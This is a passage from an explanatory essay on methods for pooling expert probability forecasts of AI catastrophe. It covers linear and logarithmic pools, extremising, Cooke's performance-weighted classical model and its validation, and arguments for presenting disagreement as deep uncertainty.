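- **The logarithmic pool** is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, turned back into a probability. The odds here are 0.25 and 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.
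- **The median** is the middle forecast, so half the forecasters lie on each side of it.

The median of two forecasts is by convention halfway between them, so it equals the linear pool. If we add a third forecaster who says 1%, the median and the linear pool differ.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 20%, 1%, 0.12% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 1% |
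| 99%, 1%, 0.12% | 33.4% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 20%, 1%, 0.0012% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 1% |

The linear pool depends almost entirely on the highest forecasts. In the last row, the sceptic is a hundred times more confident of safety, but the linear pool hasn't visibly changed. The logarithmic pool changes with the forecasts at both ends. The median changes with neither, which protects it from careless answers but also prevents a well-informed dissenter from shifting it.

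Surveys of AI researchers already use more than one of these rules, sometimes without highlighting the choice. To forecast when AI will reach various milestones, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, which is a linear pool. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) fitted the same kind of curve to answers from people at three AI conferences but combined the curves by taking medians.

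One way to choose between the pools is by scoring rule, since the linear pool matches the Brier score and the logarithmic pool matches the log score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) generalises the diversity identity to other measures of error and finds that the normalised geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean for the measure corresponding to the log score. In the example, the two forecasters' average log penalty would be 4.167 after a catastrophe and 0.112 after a safe century. The logarithmic pool's penalty would be 4.072 and 0.017, which is 0.095 lower in both cases.

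Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, proved that the linear pool guarantees the largest improvement over a randomly chosen expert under the Brier score, whatever the outcome, and that the logarithmic pool does the same under the log score. If the catastrophe happened, the linear pool would do much better under the log score than the logarithmic pool, with a penalty of 2.297, but in a century without a catastrophe it would reduce the penalty by only 0.006 compared with a randomly chosen expert.

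Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. A government that would spend very different sums on a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk has some reason to prefer the log score, and therefore the logarithmic pool. But the pool's guarantee is only relative to picking an expert at random, and 1.7% could still be a poor estimate of the risk.

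### Merging outcomes and learning new facts

Philosophers and statisticians have also compared the rules by asking which conditions a sensible pool should meet. Genest and Zidek reviewed this work in 1986, and Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) gives a more recent account.

McConway studied what happens when an analyst merges several outcomes into one or splits one into several. Suppose the concerned forecaster's 20% consists of 19% for losing control of AI and 1% for human misuse of it, and the sceptic's 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10%. The linear pool gives 9.51% for loss of control and 0.55% for misuse, which add up to 10.06%, the same total as before the split. The logarithmic pool gives 0.68% and 0.35%, which add up to only 1.0%, down from 1.7% before the split, even though neither forecaster's total has changed.

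If an analyst instead pools the odds for each question separately, the resulting probabilities may not add up. In this example they are 0.68% for loss of control, 0.32% for misuse and 1.7% for one or the other, although the first two sum to only 1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, raises this problem as an objection to averaging log odds. Medians can have the same problem. If three forecasters each give 80% to a different one of three exclusive outcomes and 10% to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

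A theorem from Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) shows that only linear pools escape this problem. As Dietrich and List state it, the theorem applies when there are more than two possible outcomes and has two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and if everyone has the same opinions, the pool must adopt them. Only linear pools with fixed weights meet both conditions. The weights must be the same for all events, so an analyst can't give a biologist more influence on pandemics and a computer scientist more influence on AI within the same pool.

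One condition that favours the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. If everyone agrees that a warning sign is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, the forecasters could each update on it before the analyst pools their answers, or the analyst could pool first and then update the result.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters update, then the analyst pools | 36.3% | 14.8% |
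| The analyst pools, then updates | 52.8% | 14.8% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Theorists call this property external Bayesianity, and Dietrich and List cite Genest (1984) for the proof. With a linear pool, someone who controls when a fact becomes public could shift the result by releasing it before or after pooling. Other rules also satisfy external Bayesianity, so it doesn't single out the logarithmic pool the way McConway's conditions single out the linear one. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that would exclude those rules too technical to be compelling.

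A good defence of the linear pool is that the discrepancy in the table comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has favoured one forecaster. The warning sign was nearly three times as probable on the concerned forecaster's view as on the sceptic's, so it is evidence about the forecasters as well as about the catastrophe. If the analyst raises the concerned forecaster's weight accordingly, from 50% to 73%, the linear pool also gives 52.8% in both orders.

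Linear pools can also, oddly, create a correlation between events that every forecaster considers unrelated. Suppose the concerned forecaster gives a 50% chance to a severe pandemic, the sceptic gives it 10%, and both think it has nothing to do with AI. The average probability of a pandemic is 30%, and the average probability of both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe is 5.0%. In the pooled opinion, a pandemic would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10.1% to 16.7%. This makes some sense if the pool represents uncertainty about which forecaster to trust, since a pandemic would suggest that the more pessimistic one had been right.

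The logarithmic pool keeps the two events independent in this simple case. But Dietrich and List report a result by Genest and Wagner (1987) that no linear or logarithmic pool always preserves independence, unless it just copies one person's forecasts. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should preserve every such independence, since some are numerical coincidences unrelated to what causes the events.

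They conclude that fairness to the participants can justify the linear pool, but accuracy can't. They favour the logarithmic pool when forecasters have the same information but interpret it differently. This roughly describes forecasters after a tournament in which both sides have spent months reading each other's arguments, but it is less true of survey respondents who have never met. The right rule therefore depends partly on why the forecasters disagree.

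### When someone answers 0%

The logarithmic pool fails when a forecaster answers exactly 0%. It multiplies the forecasters' odds together, so one such answer among a thousand makes the pooled probability zero even if the other 999 people say 50%. Dietrich and List avoid this problem by defining the rule only for forecasters who give every possibility a probability above zero.

Real surveys don't meet that condition. The AI researchers' answers on extinction included both 0% and 100%, which correspond to odds of zero and infinity. A logarithmic pool of those answers requires multiplying zero by infinity, which is undefined, so some of the answers have to be changed before they can be pooled this way.

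Analysts usually replace zero with a small number, but their choice of number then affects the result. If a third forecaster joins the example and answers 0%, counting that answer as 0.1% produces a pooled forecast of 0.67%, while counting it as 0.0001% produces 0.067%. The choice matters less when a smaller share of respondents answers zero. The 5th percentile of the researchers' answers was 0%, so perhaps one respondent in twenty gave a zero. With that share, a substitute a thousand times smaller would reduce the pooled odds by about 30%. If a fifth of respondents had answered zero, it would reduce them by 75%.

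Leaving the zeros out is worse, since it removes only the most sceptical people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a similar problem with dates. Of the 164 people who completed their survey, 15 gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers took to mean "never". They could not use those answers in the numerical analysis, so each combined date comes only from people who thought that milestone would arrive.

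Someone who answers 0% on a percentage scale has probably rounded down a chance they consider too small to matter. Researchers can check by offering odds such as one in a thousand or one in a million, though example odds can themselves lower the answers. The linear pool and the median can include a 0% forecast without adjusting it. For forecasts of 20%, 0.12% and 0%, the linear pool gives 6.7% and the median gives 0.12%.

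### Pushing the pooled forecast further out

All the rules so far give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose two experts start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence and each arrive at 90%. Each piece multiplied the odds by nine. Someone who had both would multiply the odds by 81 and reach 98.8%, but every rule in the table of pools would give 90%.

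Extremising is meant to recover what such averages lose. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give a theoretical reason for this. They proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best available forecast and doesn't correspond to any set of information someone could have, even when each original forecast does.

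*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) separates two effects that make pooled forecasts too moderate. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a person who ought to say 2% can err upwards by much more than downwards, and random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this effect, and the average of log odds arguably does too. Second, forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, which makes the mean, the median and the average of log odds all too moderate.

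For the two AI forecasts, an exponent of 1.5 turns the logarithmic pool of 1.7% into 0.23%. An exponent of 2.5 turns it into 0.004%, about one-thirtieth of the sceptic's own figure. Any exponent above about 1.66 puts the result below both forecasts. The arithmetic is the same as for the two experts at 90%, but here the concerned forecaster's 20% counts as evidence against a catastrophe because it is below 50%. That is strange, because someone who gives a one-in-five chance to the end of human prospects presumably thinks the evidence for it is strong.

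The problem is the starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremising more precisely as moving away from a prior probability, which is what forecasters would give before seeing their particular evidence. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* similarly recommends moving away from the base rate. The next table applies this to the logarithmic pool of 1.7%.

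| Starting probability | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.68% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 56% |

The same two forecasts can therefore produce a pooled probability almost anywhere from 1 in 25,000 to above 50%. The pooled forecast should go up if a catastrophe seemed very unlikely before anyone looked into it, because both forecasters have then found reasons to worry, and down if 10% was a sensible starting point. An analyst can estimate the starting point for elections or wars from past cases, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe.

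Sometimes the best adjustment is to move the average towards the base rate. On several public data sets, the method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate. The two AI forecasts lie on both sides of any base rate between 0.12% and 20%, so extremising them is hard to defend. The case for extremising is weaker still if the forecasters have already shared their evidence, because little hidden information is then left to recover.

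### How the rules did on questions that resolved

Most of the evidence for the logarithmic pool and for extremising comes from forecasts of world events. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule, which extremises the average of the log odds with a single adjustable exponent, beat several widely used alternatives. Even without extremising, the geometric mean of the odds did better on these questions than the mean or the median.

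The exponents that worked best in those data lay between about 1.2 and 3.9. That imprecision is tolerable when forecasts are near the middle of the probability scale. But for the logarithmic pool of the two AI forecasts, the lower end of the range gives 0.9% and the upper end gives about one in eight million.

The forecasting website Metaculus provides a larger test, with 899 resolved yes-or-no questions. The scores below give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

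| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised from 50% with exponent 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremised from the base rate of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The geometric mean of the odds beats the mean on both scores, even though the mean has the better theoretical guarantee for the Brier score. That guarantee concerns the worst case, and the geometric mean did better in the typical case here. But the differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, more than twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of the odds. Deciding whose forecasts to give weight to, and when, seems to matter more than the formula. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four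 people answered 100 trivia questions, the two kinds of mean did about equally well.

The last two rows of the table also overstate the benefit of extremising, because the exponent of 1.55 and the base rate of 36% were chosen with the answers already known. On a slightly smaller set of the same questions, an exponent of 2.5 gave a worse log score than not extremising. Extremising helps only when forecasts are too cautious, and Metaculus forecasters were too cautious before 2020 but much better calibrated afterwards. When the exponent for each new question was based on the previous 100, extremising had almost no advantage on the last 200 or so questions.

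A more serious objection is that none of these questions resembles AI catastrophe. Questions in the geopolitical tournament sponsored by US intelligence had an average horizon of about 100 days, and more than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes". When all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds usually differ by less than three percentage points, so a good record there is weak evidence about cases in which they differ sixfold. The Metaculus data contain no forecasts below 1% or above 99%, so the sceptic could not have entered 0.12% and the problem of zeros could not have come up.

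In principle, the right data would quickly show which pooling method is better calibrated. Across 100 unrelated questions on which forecasters had split between about 20% and 0.12%, around ten of the events should happen if the linear pool is well calibrated, and fewer than two if the logarithmic pool is. Analysts could collect such questions about ordinary rare events, such as bank failures or industrial accidents, but they would still have to assume that people disagree about those events for the same sorts of reasons they disagree about AI.

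## The case for weighting forecasters by track record

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the best economists did better than the average forecast. A decision-maker who could tell in advance which forecasters were best would also beat the average. An analyst who weights by track record tries to capture some of that advantage by testing forecasters on questions with known answers and giving more influence to those who do well.

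Risk analysts have had a formal way to weight experts by track record since the late 1980s, when the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed the classical model, which he named for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists its uses, which include nuclear safety, food-borne disease, and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

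### How the classical model works

The analyst needs two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones that matter, such as how far the sea will rise. Seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are figures that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the steps that follow:

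1. The three percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each bin.
2. A chi-square test compares those counts with the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The result is the expert's calibration score.
3. An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are.
4. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The others get weights proportional to calibration multiplied by information.
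5. The analyst uses these weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the target questions.

The chi-square test uses the statistic 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p), where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fall in a bin and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance.

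| | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and the 50th | 45% | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and the 95th | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Statistic | | 0.89 | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.66 | 0.020 |
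| Weight | | 97% | 3% |

For Expert A, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.83. A perfect score would require 4.5 true values in one bin, so 0.83 is the highest anyone can get with ten questions. Only five of the ten true values fell within Expert B's ranges, when nine should have. On calibration alone, A would get about sixty times as much weight as B.

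The information score measures how much an expert's answers differ from an even spread over a common scale. In the example, the scale for every question runs from 0 to 100, and both experts put their median at 50. A's ranges run from 35 to 65, and B's are half as wide, from 42.5 to 57.5. For each bin, the analyst divides the expert's probability by the bin's share of the scale, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the probability. The score is the sum over all bins. For A this gives 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.35) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.15), or 0.79. B scores higher, at 1.40, but this only reduces A's advantage to about 34 to one.

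Without an information score, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Someone whose ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of her medians, would get a calibration score of 0.55 however wide the ranges were.

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score on the seed questions. This often excludes experts with good scores, on the grounds that a smaller group already covers what they know. A cut-off above 0.014 would remove Expert B.

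Weights this unequal can largely determine the pooled forecast. If the forecaster who gave 20% for an AI catastrophe had A's record and the one who gave 0.12% had B's, the linear pool would be 19.4%. If the records were swapped, it would be 0.7%. Equal weights gave 10.1%.

Ten seed questions are not many for a decision of that size. If one more true value had fallen below A's 5th percentile instead of just above it, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% with ten.

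### Tests on questions held back

Weights tend to perform well on the questions used to calculate them, so they should be tested on others. Analysts can seldom use the target questions for this, because they put those questions to experts when nobody could observe the answers. Instead, they set aside some of the seed questions, calculate weights from the rest, and compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one on the questions they set aside.

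Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time and found that the weighted pool did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, a result that chance could easily produce.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that testing the weighted pool on one removed question at a time is unfair to it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If we weight the experts by the probability they gave to the results, they get equal weight. But if we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives heads a 68% chance, and the test scores it on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect. The test always uses weights that favour the expert who got the removed question wrong, so Cooke's objection is sound,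 although it doesn't show how well the weighted pool would have done in a fair test.

Cooke then split the seed questions from each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. The weighted pool did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and two co-authors later tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) preferred to hold back a fifth of the questions, in every possible combination, because weights based on few questions are unstable. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended that test to more studies.

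| Test | Questions held back | Weighted pool did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and co-authors, 2014 | Every possible division | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | A fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | A fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

The five rows share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations. Excluding duplicates and studies that Eggstaff had split into parts, Colson and Cooke count 54 successes in 73 studies. If the two kinds of pool were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in 40,000 tries.

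Much of this evidence comes from papers Cooke wrote or co-wrote, and outsiders have had mixed results. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for the weighted pool across 28 studies, but a year later they found none across 40. They also removed one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones. Still, in a 2017 report on the cost of carbon emissions, the US National Academies concluded that performance weights usually outperform a simple average.

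### What the weighted pool does better

"Better" in these tests means a higher product of calibration and information, the same measure that the method uses to set the weights. Across the 49 studies, the weighted pool had a lower average calibration score on the held-back questions than the equally weighted pool, 0.43 against 0.54, while a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5. It did better overall because its ranges were narrower. In the earlier set of 33 studies, its information score was double that of the equally weighted pool.

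Narrower ranges help an engineer choose the height of a sea wall. They are less clearly useful to a government worried about a disaster at the edge of what experts consider possible. That government might reasonably prefer the equally weighted pool's ranges, which are wider and slightly better calibrated.

A simpler measure is how far each pool's median lies from the truth. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' medians as a benchmark because most people combine forecasts that way. The benchmark's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of a pool that weighted the experts' full distributions equally. The equally weighted pool's error was therefore about 1.13 times the performance-weighted pool's (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement over the benchmark came from asking experts for ranges and combining whole distributions, which requires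 no track record.

An example from the US Centers for Disease Control shows why. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The right answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

Weighting can also make a forecast worse. In a study of flight crew errors, the weighted pool scored 7.5 times as high as the equally weighted pool, but in a study of surgical procedures it scored less than half as high. Its advantage depended mainly on whether the panel contained at least one well-calibrated expert. Cooke and colleagues found that only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 studies had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in a statistical test. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might go back to equal weights if the weights do well on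 the original seed questions but badly on those held back.

### Whether expertise can be measured this way

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader objection in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They doubted that unequal weights would bring significant benefits, because valid and reliable measures of real expertise are hard to construct. An expert might understand volcanoes better than the rest of a panel but be poor at expressing her uncertainty as percentiles, and her answers to the seed questions would then lower her weight. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke replied that their evaluation had left out the extensive public data on how experts perform.

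Those data do count against one version of the objection, that differences in score are just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by taking the panel's answers to each seed question and assigning them at random to imaginary experts, repeating the process 1,000 times per study. If the differences were just luck, the real panel's average calibration score would be expected to exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

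So some experts are consistently better than others at this kind of question. Bolger and Rowe's more important doubt was whether that skill extends to the target questions, and the result doesn't establish that it does. Testing experts on held-back seed questions can't establish it either, because the same analyst wrote all the seed questions, usually about things that someone could look up or measure soon afterwards.

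### Experts on melting ice sheets

In a study conducted in 2018 and published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the classical model for a question whose answer nobody can check for a very long time, as with AI risk. They asked 20 experts how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level, with projections as far ahead as 2300. The experts also answered 16 seed questions.

Cooke and colleagues used this panel to show how unstable the weights can be. They calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seed questions. Twelve of the twenty experts never received any weight. Seven of the other eight received all the weight in at least one set and none in another. Changing three seed questions could therefore shift all the weight from one expert to another. Cooke and colleagues concede that such tests support the weighting method in general but not the particular weights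 a study produces.

An earlier ice-sheet panel had ten experts and 11 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke calculated a single set of weights for it, one expert received all the weight. The weighted forecast scored two and a half times as high as the equally weighted pool on the original seed questions, but about 12% lower on questions held back. A policymaker who relied on the weights would have ignored the other nine experts and probably gained nothing.

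That earlier panel also led to a dispute about what to do when experts' ranges don't overlap. De Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the results by averaging the experts' percentiles, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles produces a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original and contains no value that either expert thinks likely. A linear pool of the two distributions preserves the disagreement by spreading probability over both ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaged percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level. The same mistake is easy to make with AI forecasts, for example by averaging experts' earliest and latest plausible dates for human-level AI.

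### Weighting in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence that past scores are useful. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a multi-year tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project used the results of its more than 3,000 participants to pick a small group of superforecasters. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. They see it as support for their own approach from a very different field, in which ordinary citizens answered questions about current events.

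But tournaments and the classical model reward slightly different things. Tournaments typically average a score such as the Brier score over individual questions. Cooke objects to this with an example of two forecasters who each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days. Each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. The first is perfectly calibrated, yet the second, who is badly calibrated, gets a much better Brier score (0.083 against 0.168, where lower is better).

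Cooke regards that as a defect in the score, but many people would rather have the second forecaster's advice. Anyone who noticed the pattern in her forecasts would know every evening whether it would rain. However, users can exploit such a pattern only after seeing many outcomes. A treasury that multiplies a 5% chance of catastrophe by eight billion lives takes the number at face value, which makes calibration more important for AI risk than for rain.

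The example is also relevant to Clemen's other question, whether the classical model encourages experts to answer each question honestly. The model's guarantee of honesty is weaker than the Brier score's. Over a long series of questions, an expert does best if the probabilities she reports match her beliefs about how often true values will fall into each bin, but she has no separate incentive for each answer.

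In the classical model, seed questions are supposed to come from the same field as the target questions. The superforecasters' record is mostly in geopolitics, so it would not qualify them for a high weight on AI. A decision-maker who trusted tournament records completely would nonetheless adopt the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and ignore the AI experts' 3%.

### Finding seed questions for AI catastrophe

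Volcanologists can write seed questions about real eruptions, but analysts of AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to ask about. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) identify a related difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually list in advance how their systems might fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, so nobody can list all their possible failures and write questions about each one.

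The relevance of the seed questions is a bigger problem than their number. The panels that Colson and Cooke studied answered between 7 and 17 seed questions, and 38 questions from the 2022 existential risk tournament have known outcomes. But a seed question helps only if the people who answer it well are also likely to be right about the target question.

Benchmark scores are the easiest outcomes to use for building a track record. An analyst could ask experts for percentiles of the best score on a given test in six months, and would soon have dozens of answers to check. Sarma and colleagues warn that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years and that some models were trained on the test questions. Analysts would therefore have to replace the tests regularly and keep some of them private.

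In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried using benchmarks to check forecasts of risks that nobody can observe directly. They had panels of language models, in place of human experts, predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given other agents' results. The two leading models they tested had average errors of about five percentage points. The ranges that panel members gave were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the agent was better than every agent whose results the panel had seen. Good results on seed questions are therefore least reassuring for catastrophe forecasts, which are mostly about systems more capable than any that exist.

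When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ice-sheet study with language models, they gave every panel member equal weight instead of weighting them by their benchmark results. They treat accuracy on checkable questions as a minimum requirement, so meeting it doesn't prove an estimator right. This use of seed questions is more cautious than Cooke's and may suit AI risk better, because it could exclude plainly overconfident forecasters without letting the top scorer determine the result.

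Counts of AI incidents are closer to the subject because they concern harm. Experts could forecast how many AI-assisted frauds a regulator will record next year, or how many hospitals will report attacks that used AI. But these counts would depend partly on how carefully people report incidents, and someone who predicts fraud well may not understand how AI might kill a billion people.

Policy events, such as whether a government will restrict the release of a model by a certain date, test a different kind of knowledge. Many arguments about catastrophe depend on whether institutions would react in time, and a forecaster who repeatedly misjudges governments is less credible on that point. Policy questions need exact wording, and even then an event can leave the answer unclear, as the suspension of access to two Anthropic models did for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A yes-or-no outcome also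 gives an analyst less information than a quantity, so the analyst would need to ask many policy questions or ask for dates.

With all three kinds of question, an expert's hits and misses can be correlated, but the calibration score assumes they are independent. AI benchmarks, for example, tend to rise together. If an expert underestimated the general pace of progress, all ten true values might fall above her 95th percentiles. Her calibration score would then be less than one in a trillion, even though she had made only one mistake. If progress later slowed, an expert who had expected too much progress could score just as badly. Analysts could reduce the problem by mixing questions about capabilities, harm and policy, but they would still need to treat several questions about one trend as a single piece of evidence.

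The forecasters also have to disagree on the seed questions. Suppose that the concerned forecaster and the sceptic gave 20% and 0.12% to AI catastrophe, and also to each of a series of smaller, unrelated accidents. If each forecaster's weight were multiplied by the probability they had given to the actual outcome, each accident that happened would raise the concerned forecaster's weight relative to the sceptic's by a factor of 167. Each one that did not happen would raise the sceptic's relative weight by a factor of 1.25, so it would take about 23 of these to cancel one accident. A few dozen such questions could give the two forecasters very different weights. But if both gave nearly the same answers about next year's benchmarks, frauds and regulations, their weights would stay nearly equal however many questions they answered.

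Breaking a catastrophe into steps can yield more relevant questions. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which divided nuclear accidents into smaller failures, estimated a probability for each, and combined them into an overall risk. An AI-assisted cyberattack also has stages, such as finding a flaw, breaking in and spreading through a network, and analysts can test AI systems on each one. Experts who disagree about the whole attack might also disagree about one of these stages, which would make a question about it a good seed question. The approach is harder to apply to a loss of control over AI, because experts disagree about what the steps would be.

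## The case for treating the spread as deep uncertainty

Experts who disagree about the steps that would lead to a loss of control over AI work from different models of the world. Those who favor treating the spread as deep uncertainty think no formula can sensibly merge forecasts from rival models. They would show decision-makers the full range of forecasts and the reasoning behind each. Climate researchers made this case in the 1990s, on a subject with far more data than AI risk has.

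### Climate experts with different models

In 1995, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University and David Keith published the results of detailed interviews in which climate scientists gave probability distributions for several quantities, including climate sensitivity (the average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter for the US Climate Change Science Program, compares the two sets of answers. All but one of the experts broadly agreed about climate sensitivity, which scientists had discussed widely, but they disagreed much more about the temperature difference, even though the two quantities are closely related. When Morgan and two colleagues later interviewed forest ecologists, the experts in some cases disagreed about whether a doubling of carbon dioxide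 would raise or lower the amount of carbon in forests.

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that difficulty in combining opinions should be "a warning flag", and that analysts who run into it should look for a different kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula for combining them. He thought that climate analysts too often wrote as if for a benevolent world dictator who would do one cost-benefit calculation for everybody. In practice there are many decision-makers with different interests, and few of them need a single combined forecast.

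Morgan argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that if experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. For example, a linear pool of the concerned forecaster's 20% and the sceptic's 0.12% gives 10.1%, which neither of them believes. Morgan generally prefers to show the range of individual judgments. CCSP adds that a panel of experts isn't a random sample scattered around the truth. The outlier may be right and everyone else wrong, so an analyst should work through each expert's view and see whether the decision changes.

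Morgan objects most strongly to combining forecasts that will go into a nonlinear model. Suppose 20% and 0.12% were the chances of catastrophe in each decade, and a government wanted to know the risk over a century. The concerned forecaster's figure implies 89% and the sceptic's implies 1.2%, which average 45%. But an analyst who averages the two figures first and then calculates the risk over ten decades gets 65%.

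These arguments are compatible with asking experts for numbers, which Morgan thinks are better than words. When he asked members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. Individual experts' numbers can also reveal overconfidence in a consensus. In a study of how airborne particles affect the climate, 13 of 24 experts gave lower bounds clearly below the one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published.

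Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, also describes when combining rival models is reasonable. Analysts who can list all the models can analyse each one and combine the results, or at least work out the highest and lowest outcomes if they can't give the models probabilities. If they can't list the models, they may still be able to set rough bounds. AI catastrophe is probably closest to this last case.

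Morgan also warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it, and that this becomes more likely the more the outcome depends on human behaviour. The warning applies to AI more than to climate, because AI outcomes depend heavily on what companies and governments do.

### The argument that AI risk probabilities are too unreliable

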